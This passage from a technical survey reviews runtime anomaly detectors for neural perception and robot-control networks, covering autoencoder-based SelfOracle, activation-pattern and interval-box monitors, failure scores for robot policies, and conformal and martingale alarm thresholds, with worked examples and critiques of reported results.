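Training takes a normal observation *o* and a random vector *z* from a standard Gaussian, and picks a point on the straight line between them, *o*ₛ = *o* + *s*(*z* − *o*), with *s* between 0 and 1. The network *v*(*o*ₛ, *s*) learns to predict the direction *z* − *o*. At run time, the monitor starts from a new observation and follows the predicted directions to a noise vector *ẑ*. Normal observations should lead to vectors that resemble Gaussian noise, whose log density falls as squared length grows, so the monitor uses ‖*ẑ*‖² as the score. Computing the density of *o*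 itself would require an integral that is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

To save time, the implementation takes a single step:

*ẑ* = *o* + *v*(*o*, 0).

This makes the score less of a density estimate than its name suggests. At *s* = 0 the network receives *o* but no information about *z*, whose mean is zero. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is therefore −*o*, and a perfectly trained network would give *ẑ* = 0 for every normal observation. The score measures how far the network's output is from −*o*. If the network outputs (−0.9, 0.6) for the familiar observation (1.0, −0.5), then *ẑ* is (0.1, 0.1) and the score is 0.02. If it outputs (−1.5, −1.0) for the unfamiliar observation (4, 3), the score is 10.25. But a network that has learned to reverse the sign of any input would output (−4, −3) for that same observation and give a score of zero, much as the autoencoder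 copied the black image. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same formula, calls the score an "energy-style residual".

Following the whole path avoids this shortcut but can still give a strange input a good score. Observations in one of the simulated tasks have 274 dimensions, so the squared length of Gaussian noise averages 274, with a standard deviation of about 23. Normal inputs therefore almost never land near length zero, even though the Gaussian density is highest there. If the flow maps an unusual input to zero, that input gets the best possible score.

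### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tests reconstruction error on simulated cars that a neural network steers from camera images. Its tool, SelfOracle, compares each frame from the front camera with its reconstruction and averages the error over recent frames, so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of those errors, 5 or 1 per cent, should exceed it.

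The tests covered three driving networks on three tracks, in 72 simulations of two laps each. All training took place in sunshine. In most test runs the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog of varying intensity until some cars crashed or left the road. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a detection only if its window ended more than four seconds before a failure.

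| Detector, with the false-alarm rate it was set for | Failures detected | False alarms per window, changed conditions | False alarms per window, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder, 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder, 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

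DeepRoad, an earlier method, compares image features with those of the training set. Stocco and colleagues had to write their own version of it. The simple autoencoder, with a single hidden layer, did about as well as the variational autoencoder. A recurrent network that predicted each frame from earlier ones raised no false alarms in sunshine but detected only 10 per cent of failures at the 5 per cent setting.

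The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent alongside the 77 per cent detection rate, but the detailed results give 4.6 per cent for that setting. With a window every three seconds, that higher rate means nearly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving. The stricter setting would raise one about every 25 minutes but would miss 44 per cent of failures. In changed conditions, the variational autoencoder at the looser setting raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones.

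SelfOracle could warn up to six seconds ahead with little loss of accuracy. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the weather on the tracks worsened gradually and was often visible long before a crash. The driving networks had also learned to complete their laps in sunshine without failing, so the test mainly shows that the detector recognises bad weather in which cars tend to crash. It can't show whether the detector would catch a steering error on a familiar road. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the related criticism that SelfOracle has no access to the driving network's inner workings and is linked to it only by their shared training set.

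### Retraining the detector on data from the road

A year later, Stocco and Tonella's *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* attributed many of these errors to a mismatch between the detector and the network it monitors. The detector raises false alarms when the driving network can handle more kinds of input than it can, and misses real danger when the reverse is true. For instance, the drone's autoencoder may raise an alarm in snow that it cannot reconstruct, even though the camera network still finds the pad. If the autoencoder reconstructs fog well, it will raise no alarm when the network loses the pad in fog.

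Training two networks to generalise equally well is difficult, so Stocco and Tonella adjusted the detector after deployment. Their method collects frames that triggered an alarm while the car was driving well and adds them to the detector's training set. This needs no human labels, because an autoencoder learns only to copy its input.

Two methods were tried for judging whether the car was driving well. The first repeats the steering prediction with random parts of the network switched off and checks that the answers agree. The second checks that the car is within 1.5 m of its ideal path. In sunshine, the first method recognised 64 of 65 false alarms and the second recognised 30. However, the repeated predictions took so much computing time that the car drove worse above 15 miles an hour.

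After retraining, the variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate fell from 5.12 to 0.09 per cent in sunshine and from 13.48 to 1.05 per cent in light rain. The new test runs used the same track, so they do not show how the detector would perform elsewhere. There is also little evidence on missed detections, because only two failures occurred. The detector caught both of them before and after retraining.

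The method can also train the detector to classify dangerous conditions as normal. If the car happens to stay on its path through dense fog, those frames enter the training set as normal, and the detector may raise no alarm the next time, when the car leaves its path.

### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies these scores to robot policies, which are networks that learn from human demonstrations to turn camera images and joint positions into movements. In this work, a case is usually a whole run, which either completes the task or fails.

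Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They set the thresholds by conformal prediction on successful runs. In simulation, logpZO was the most accurate in 9 or 10 of 16 comparisons (the paper gives both numbers), and PCA-kmeans in none. On the real robots, logpZO was the most accurate in 7 of 12 comparisons and PCA-kmeans in one. The logpZO score often jumped at a visible mishap, such as when a hammer slipped while one arm was passing it to the other. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 possible action sequences.

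Accuracy was still moderate. The study uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best proposed score in each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robots, but a designer would not know in advance which score would be best. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

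*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two scores on five other tasks and added random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate a second, frozen network with random weights. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which is small for familiar embeddings.

| Score | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
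|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% |
| Random network distillation | 89% | 55% |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. The logpZO score detected every failure when a robot pushed a chair under a table, but only 17 per cent when a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into place. PCA-kmeans raised an alarm on every run of the chair task, including the successful ones. Each of the two real-world tasks had only 20 test runs. Römer and colleagues also wrote their own versions of PCA-kmeans and logpZO to compare with the method they were proposing. This is common practice, but it may put the older scores at a disadvantage.

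Many of the false alarms came from novelty that the policies could handle. Römer and colleagues had changed the size of blocks or moved the targets, and in the sorting task the robot still succeeded in 57 per cent of the changed runs. A detector trained on the original blocks responds to the change whether or not the policy can handle it. Using the policy's embeddings helps somewhat, because an encoder trained for the task tends to drop irrelevant visual detail. Random network distillation performed significantly worse when the researchers trained it on raw images instead. Their own method, which raises an alarm only if the policy's proposed actions are also uncertain, detected 92 per cent of failures, with false alarms on 35 per cent of successful runs.

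Xu and colleagues had the same problem on real robots when they crumpled the towel beforehand or used one of a new colour. With thresholds set under normal conditions, some scores flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but designers can collect such runs only for changes they foresee. Some of the alarms may have been justified, because many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these should perhaps count as failures.

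Both scores remain in use for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that also take instructions in words. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies PCA-kmeans, as a baseline, to the embeddings from which the model produces its actions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* trains one logpZO model on successful runs and another on failed ones, and subtracts the second score from the first. An embedding that gets similar scores from both models then ends up near zero, which should reduce false alarms from inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. But a new kind of failure may also end up near zero, and the method needs recordings of failures, which the original did not.

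## Detectors that read the network's internal activations

A monitor can reduce the mismatch between an autoencoder and the camera network by reading values inside the camera network itself. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, and the result is the neuron's activation. For each image, the monitor takes the list of activations from one layer and compares it with the lists that the training images produced.

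A network's confidence score is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, though it is a simpler signal than the internal activations. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95 per cent confidence.

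### On-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that keeps only one bit per neuron. It watches a layer that uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The bit is 1 (on) if the neuron's activation is above zero and 0 (off) otherwise.

After training the network, the engineers run the training images through it again. For each image the network classifies correctly, they add the image's on-off pattern to a set for that class. At run time, the network classifies a new image, and the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

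Suppose a simplified drone network only classifies images as "pad" or "no pad", and the watched layer has four neurons.

| Training image of a pad | Activations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| In sunshine | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0 | 1010 |
| Under cloud | 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1010 |
| After rain | 1.2, 0, 0.7, 0.1 | 1011 |

The set for "pad" is {1010, 1011}. A new image with the pattern 1000 triggers an alarm, although it differs from the first pattern in only one neuron. To tolerate such differences, designers add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions, that is, every pattern within a Hamming distance γ. With γ = 1, the set gains 1000, 0010, 1110, 1001, 0011 and 1111, and contains 8 of the 16 possible patterns. With γ = 2, it contains all but 0100 and 0101. With γ = 3, it contains all 16, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

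A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so Cheng and colleagues store the set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another and merges branches that lead to the same result. A lookup takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The diagram also makes it easy to widen the set to include every pattern within distance 1 of a stored one, by ignoring each bit in turn. For example, 001 becomes –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash stands for either value.

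The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. In larger layers, engineers monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question. For the last layer before the output, a neuron's influence is usually the weight that connects it to the class.

### Tight sets and loose sets

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. The digit network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images and the traffic-sign network 3.27 per cent. For the traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

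| Images | γ | Outside the stored set | Share of these that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.1% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.2% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.5% |

With γ = 0, the traffic-sign monitor raised an alarm on about a third of the images, ten times the network's error rate, and the network had classified nine in ten of those images correctly. With γ = 3, more than half the alarms were on images the network had misclassified. Cheng and colleagues recommend widening the set until, on validation data, an alarm is likely to indicate a misclassification.

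The wider sets let more errors through, which the table does not show. For the digits, its percentages imply that the monitor caught about 69 per cent of all misclassified images with γ = 0, 37 per cent with γ = 1 and 16 per cent with γ = 2. A designer who chose γ only to make alarms credible would therefore get a monitor that misses most errors. The traffic-sign figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. They are consistent with a sample of as few as 240 images, and the 54.5 per cent would then be six images out of eleven.

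These results are from 2018 and concern small networks. In their later tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a 2023 detector that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor. It also extends the method to convolutional layers, which process images region by region.

### Interval boxes

An on-off pattern is the same whether a neuron's activation is 0.4 or 40. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead stores, for each class, the lowest and highest activation of every neuron in a layer over the correctly classified training images. These ranges define a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's activations fall outside the box for its predicted class.

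A single box can include large regions with no training data. Suppose four training images of the pad give two neurons the activations (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.8). The box extends from 0.2 to 0.9 for the first neuron and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the second. It contains (0.85, 0.35), although no training image combined a high first value with a low second one. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the points with k-means and draw a box around each group. The two smaller boxes exclude (0.85, 0.35), but they also exclude (0.55, 0.55), which might come from an ordinary pad in intermediate light.

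Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron. On the digits, the box monitor checked 10,000 images in about 2 seconds while watching four layers. The pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer, and it ran out of memory while being built for a layer of 84 neurons. Building the boxes took about 8 seconds, plus nearly 160 seconds of grouping, compared with 48 seconds to build the pattern monitor.

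Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on some of the classes in a data set and then running them on all the classes. Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms but can cause the monitor to miss more novel inputs. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent was enough to remove all false alarms. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to establish the full extent of the boxes, so the researchers used coarser groups and enlarged every box by 10 per cent.

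The monitor never raises an alarm at an image used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that every alarm is justified once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. They simulated convergence by adding the test images to the construction data, and the false alarms disappeared. This was guaranteed because the monitor had now been built from those images, so it does not show how often new images would cause false alarms. The more informative result is that the monitor often detected nearly as many novelties with the larger boxes as before.

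Boxes can also support a conditional proof about the network. Verifying a whole image network usually takes too much computation, but engineers can try to prove that no point in the box leads the layers after the monitored one to produce an unsafe output. The proof then holds for every input whose activations stay inside the box, and the monitor checks this condition during operation. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe this use as one of the original reasons for building box monitors. Engineers must still be able to define an unsafe output.

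### Boxes for correct and incorrect decisions

The monitors described so far discard the training images that the network got wrong. Wu and colleagues also build boxes from these images, so each class has one set of boxes for correct decisions and another for incorrect ones. The monitor accepts an input that lies only in a "correct" box, outputs "uncertain" if the input lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else.

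In one worked example, a small network assigns six training inputs to class 1, four correctly and two incorrectly. The correct inputs form two groups, one with activations between about 0.06 and 0.22 and the other between 0.61 and 0.79. The incorrect inputs form a third group, with activations between 0.28 and 0.39. The monitor uses a separate box around each group. It accepts a new input at (0.14, 0.13), which falls in the first "correct" box, and rejects one at (0.58, 0.56), which falls in no box. If the designers had drawn one large box around all four correct inputs, the monitor would have accepted the second input too. The "incorrect" box would also have lain entirely inside the "correct" one, so the monitor would have labelled any input there "uncertain".

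When many verdicts are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate right from wrong decisions in that layer. Designers can shrink the boxes to find out which. To measure how coarse the boxes are, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into equal cells (the "resolution" in the title) and calculate the share that the small boxes touch. In one example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, a coverage of 0.28.

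They then built 480 monitors for a digit network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve grouping settings, and tested them on equal numbers of digits and pictures of clothing. At the last layer, the monitors wrongly rejected very few digits but wrongly accepted many inputs. Finer grouping reduced these wrong acceptances, although the best setting varied by class. If the grouping is so fine that each box contains a single training point, the monitor rejects almost everything new. Clothing is also an easy test because it looks nothing like digits. Cheng and colleagues used the same pair of data sets in their tutorial and cite their own choice as an example of how not to collect test data.

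### What the robustness proof covers

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that slight changes in lighting on a laboratory race track could cause false alarms at rates around 1 per cent, which he considers unacceptable for autonomous driving. To address this, he stores a range of activations for each training image that covers every small disturbance of that image.

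The designer chooses a layer to disturb, which may be the input image itself, and a limit Δ on how far each value in that layer may move. The method then calculates bounds on the activation of each monitored neuron. For example, a neuron that computes 2*a* − *b* from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4 has an activation of 0.6. With Δ = 0.1, *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. The activation therefore lies between 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the monitor widens its box to include that whole range. For on-off patterns, a neuron whose range lies entirely above the threshold gets a 1, and one whose range lies entirely at or below it gets a 0. If the range crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts both values.

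Cheng proves that the monitor never raises an alarm on an input if every value it produces at the chosen layer is within Δ of the corresponding value for some training input. The proof does not establish that the network classifies such an input correctly, or that the monitor will detect an input far from all the training images. The guarantee also covers fewer harmless changes than the word "robust" may suggest. If Δ is measured at the input, the guarantee covers a slight brightening of every pixel, but not a shift of the image by a few pixels, which can change the values along every edge by much more than Δ. It also applies to a monitor with one set of patterns for all the training data. If each class has its own set, a small disturbance that changes the predicted class makes the monitor check a different set, which may not contain the pattern.

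On the track, the new construction reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. If these figures are percentages of frames and the camera takes ten frames a second, false alarms fell from one every 16 seconds to one every 80. Cheng says the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some of the monitors he tried had no false alarms because they hardly ever raised an alarm.

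### Which layer to watch

Most designers monitor layers close to the output. They assume that activations there are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes, whereas earlier layers still contain details such as texture and lighting. But a late layer may have discarded the detail that distinguishes a new object from a familiar one.

Henzinger and colleagues tested a monitor on every combination of the last three hidden layers of a digit-classification network. When the network had learned most of the digits, monitoring the last hidden layer was enough. When it had learned only a few, monitoring all three layers detected more novelties than monitoring any single layer. The monitor accepts an image only if it passes the check at every monitored layer, so each extra layer can only add alarms, some of them false.

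Large layers have a similar problem, because one neuron slightly outside its range is enough to trigger an alarm. The tutorial describes a method by Hashemi and colleagues that tolerates a fixed number of such neurons. The tutorial also notes that most methods give no guidance on which layer to watch, so designers have to compare layers on validation data.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

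A robot policy outputs movements rather than classes, so there is no predicted class with a stored set to check against. Recent detectors for vision-language-action models instead learn a failure score from the activations.

*SAFE* (2025) trains its detector on both successful and failed runs. At each step *t*, it condenses the activations of the policy's last layer into a single vector *e*ₜ. A small network *g* turns this vector into a number, and the function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

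*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)).

If the first four steps contribute 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score after each step is 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. Training pushes the contributions towards 1 in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. Nobody has to mark the moment of failure, but this means the detector is also trained on the faultless early steps of a failed run as if they were failures. A second version replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps.

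The detector is meant to detect failures in tasks it has never encountered. The results below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
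| *SAFE*, recurrent | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The nearest-neighbour score is a new vector's distance to stored successes minus its distance to stored failures, and it needs no training. *SAFE* improves on it by only about 0.04 on new tasks. In two of the four combinations, a method that compares the policy's proposed actions did better on new tasks than either version of *SAFE*. But *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond per step, while the methods that beat it sample ten actions each time.

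Results were much weaker on a real robot arm. With 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no detector exceeded 0.64 on new tasks. The paper suggests that the real failures were too varied to share a pattern in the activations. In one set of simulations, activations from failures in different tasks lay close together, but the arm in those failures typically moved into odd positions and out of the camera's view, and the detector may partly have recognised that. *SAFE* sets its threshold by conformal prediction on the training tasks, and in three of five test settings the false-alarm rate per run on new tasks exceeded the chosen rate.

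Elapsed time can also distort these comparisons. One of the simulators stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would score perfectly. *SAFE* therefore evaluates all runs of a task in that simulator only up to the length of the shortest one.

In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use only successful runs to train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to estimate the share of the task that remains. They label step *t* of a *T*-step run with a remaining share of 1 − *t*/*T*. At run time, the monitor computes a score by subtracting the share that should remain after *t* steps of an average successful run from the probe's estimate. If such runs take 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate of 0.8 then gives a score of 0.3, so the robot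 is behind schedule. Negative scores, for robots ahead of schedule, never cause an alarm.

The passage of time alone can also raise this score. At step 300 the expected remainder is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe correctly indicates that the task is finished. A slow success can therefore look like a failure, so evaluations of whole runs need a correction like the one in *SAFE*.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested several detectors on 600 simulated runs of one policy, half of them failures. The logpZO score, computed from the policy's activations, reached an area under the curve of 0.90 when the training data included all six tasks, but only 0.63 on tasks it had not seen. The running-total version of *SAFE*, which was also trained on 300 failed runs, fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. This supports the view that a detector trained only on successes tends to mistake a new task for a failure.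 Bhardwaj and colleagues report headline figures of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots for their own probe, and say these match or exceed *SAFE*. But *SAFE* scores above 0.788 in their detailed simulation results, so the headline figures seem to use a different measure.

Detectors of the *SAFE* type have trouble with new surroundings as well as new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that they can warn late or miss failures when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. It proposes training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions. Altering both together helped more than altering either alone.

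*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It measures how far the last layer's activations deviate from those on the training data, and how much successive plans disagree about the movements they both cover. It can miss a robot that stops halfway or carries out the wrong instruction when the activations resemble those on the training data and the plans agree. The paper suggests adding a separate vision-language model to judge whether the robot is following the instruction, but such external models are slow. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their probe ran 5 to 20,000 times faster.

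## Turning an anomaly score into an alarm

Turning an anomaly score into an alarm requires a threshold. SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors, so its false-alarm rate depends on how well that distribution fits. Conformal prediction ranks scores from held-out data and uses one of them as the threshold, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Xu and colleagues applied it to robot policies, as did *SAFE*.

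### A threshold from ranked scores

In the common version, split conformal prediction, designers divide their recordings of normal operation into two parts. They train the detector on one part and use it to score the *n* cases in the other, the calibration set. They have to keep the calibration cases out of training, because a detector trained on them would probably score them lower than new cases of the same kind.

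If a new normal case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, every order of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. Ties aside, the new score then has the same chance of taking each of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. It lies at or below the *k*-th smallest calibration score, *s*₍ₖ₎, if it takes one of the first *k* places:

P(*s*ₙₑw ≤ *s*₍ₖ₎) = *k* / (*n* + 1).

A false-alarm rate of at most α requires this probability to be at least 1 − α. The smallest whole number that achieves it is

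*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm if a new score exceeds *s*₍ₖ₎.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, *k* is 0.95 × 100 = 95. A new normal score exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it ranks in the top five of all 100 scores, so the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. The "+ 1" matters when there are few scores. With 20 scores and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest, and the false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the 18th smallest and the rate would be 3/21, or 14 per cent.

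With five calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the sixth-lowest score, because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 rounds up to 6, but there are only five scores. Even the highest of them is too low, because a new normal score exceeds it with probability 1/6. No finite threshold guarantees a 10 per cent false-alarm rate in this case, and a monitor with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration scores for a rate of 10 per cent, 19 for 5 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent.

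Designers also have to decide what counts as one case. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one drone landing are nearly identical, and they are not exchangeable with a frame from the next day's landing. If the designers record 99 landings and take the highest score from each, the 5 per cent refers to whole landings. That figure is easier to use, but collecting the data requires 99 flights.

### The conformal p-value

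The same ranking can express how unusual a new score *s* is. Its conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1).

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. An alarm at *p* ≤ 0.05 is the same rule as an alarm above the 95th smallest calibration score. A normal case has at most a 5 per cent chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, at most a 20 per cent chance of 0.2 or less, and so on. With *n* calibration scores, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1), however strange the input, so the minimum with five scores is 1/6, or about 0.17.

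### What the guarantee averages over

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all normal cases, so the rate in a particular situation can be higher or lower. Suppose nine in ten landings take place in daylight and one in ten at dusk. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the daylight landings and 41 per cent of those at dusk, the overall rate is 5 per cent, but an operator who mostly flies at dusk would find the monitor useless. Designers can set a separate threshold for dusk, but then they need enough recordings from dusk and a reliable way to tell which threshold applies.

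The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. A set that happens to contain few high scores gives a low threshold, and so more false alarms. If all cases are independent, a threshold set from 99 scores has a true false-alarm rate between about 1.7 and 10 per cent for 95 out of 100 calibration sets. With 999 scores, the range narrows to about 3.7 to 6.4 per cent.

The calculation does not account for missed detections. A detector that output random numbers would also meet the 5 per cent guarantee, but would raise an alarm on only 5 per cent of the dangerous cases.

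### Testing at every frame

Even a small false-alarm rate per frame makes a false alarm likely over enough frames. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent normal frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Designers can divide the permitted error among the frames, for example by allowing each of 100 frames 0.01 per cent to keep the total within 1 per cent. This works even if the frames are dependent, but a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 9,999 calibration scores, and the designers must know the number of frames in advance. Calibrating on the highest score of each landing avoids the division, but works only if new landings last about as long as the recorded ones. Both methods compare each frame with the threshold separately, so ten moderately odd frames in a row raise no alarm unless at least one of them exceeds the threshold by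 itself.

Imagine instead a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and, before each frame, bets that it will look unusual. The bets are fair, which means that as long as the frames are normal, the gambler's expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it. A process with this property is a martingale. If the expected capital can also fall, it is a supermartingale. The gambler never bets more than the current capital, so the capital *M*ₜ cannot become negative. Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's thesis of 1939, then states that

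P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, and let *q* be the probability that this ever happens. Stopping a sequence of fair bets cannot raise the expected capital above the initial 1. The expected capital is at least *q*/α, so *q* is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

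A simple bet on p-values multiplies the capital by 0.5/√*p*. This factor is above 1 for p-values below 0.25 and averages 1 if all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Factor | 0.625 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capital | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 7.81 | 39.1 |

With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm at frame 5, when the capital passes 20. A fixed rule of *p* ≤ 0.05 would have raised one at frame 3, but without a guarantee on false alarms over the whole run.

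The bet is fair only if small p-values remain rare regardless of earlier frames, and video violates this condition. After a frame with a p-value of 0.01, the next frame usually shows much the same scene and has a similar p-value, so a single odd view can multiply the capital repeatedly. A shared calibration set can cause the same problem more slowly. If it contains too few high scores, p-values are slightly too small in every later frame, and the capital can keep growing even when nothing is wrong.

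### Cai and Koutsoukos's detector

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) was an early application of these ideas to driving. It combined conformal p-values with two kinds of learned score: the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder and the distance to a centre in deep support vector data description.

They calculate the p-value as the share of calibration scores at or above the new one, without the "+ 1". An input stranger than the whole calibration set therefore gets a p-value of zero. They then combine *N* p-values in the mixture martingale

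*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ *ε* *p*ₖ^(*ε*−1) d*ε*.

For *ε* = 0.5, each factor in the product is 0.5/√*p*, as in the example above. Averaging over all values of *ε* means the designers don't have to choose one. A p-value of zero makes the formula infinite, so an implementation needs a lower limit for *p*.

The two detectors obtain their *N* p-values differently. The autoencoder version draws *N* codes for a single image, decodes them and calculates a p-value from each reconstruction error. Each new image then adds log *M* − *δ* to a running total of evidence, *S*, which cannot fall below zero, and an alarm follows when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. For example, with *δ* = 6 and *τ* = 156, images with log *M* = 26 add 20 each, and the eighth triggers the alarm.

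The distance version has only one score per image, so it uses the p-values of the last *N* images and raises an alarm when log *M* exceeds *τ*. Cai and Koutsoukos chose a sliding window because consecutive images are correlated, and a martingale over the whole drive would keep growing even on normal input. They assume images within a short window are close enough to exchangeable.

They first tested the detectors on emergency braking in the CARLA driving simulator. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller brakes. The car starts about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h, and the camera takes 20 frames a second. The researchers trained the distance-estimating network and both detectors on 8,160 images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and calibrated the detectors on another 2,040 images. During the test runs, the rain setting rose,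 which affected the images but not the road's grip. In one run with heavy rain, the distance error reached almost 11 m and the car crashed.

Of 200 test runs, 108 stayed within the range of rain used in training and 92 went beyond it. The table lists some of the settings tested, with the delay counted from the frame at which the rain setting passed 20.

| Detector | *N* | Threshold *τ* | Runs with a false alarm (of 108) | Missed runs (of 92) | Average delay (frames) |
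|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.9 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Distance to centre | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 20.9 |
| Distance to centre | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Distance to centre | 20 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Distance to centre | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

A delay of 18.7 frames is just under a second, in which a car at 95 km/h covers about 25 m. Zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7 per cent per run. A run lasts about seven seconds, so that could mean a false alarm about every four minutes. The true rate may be higher, because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames and seem to have used the same runs to measure the errors.

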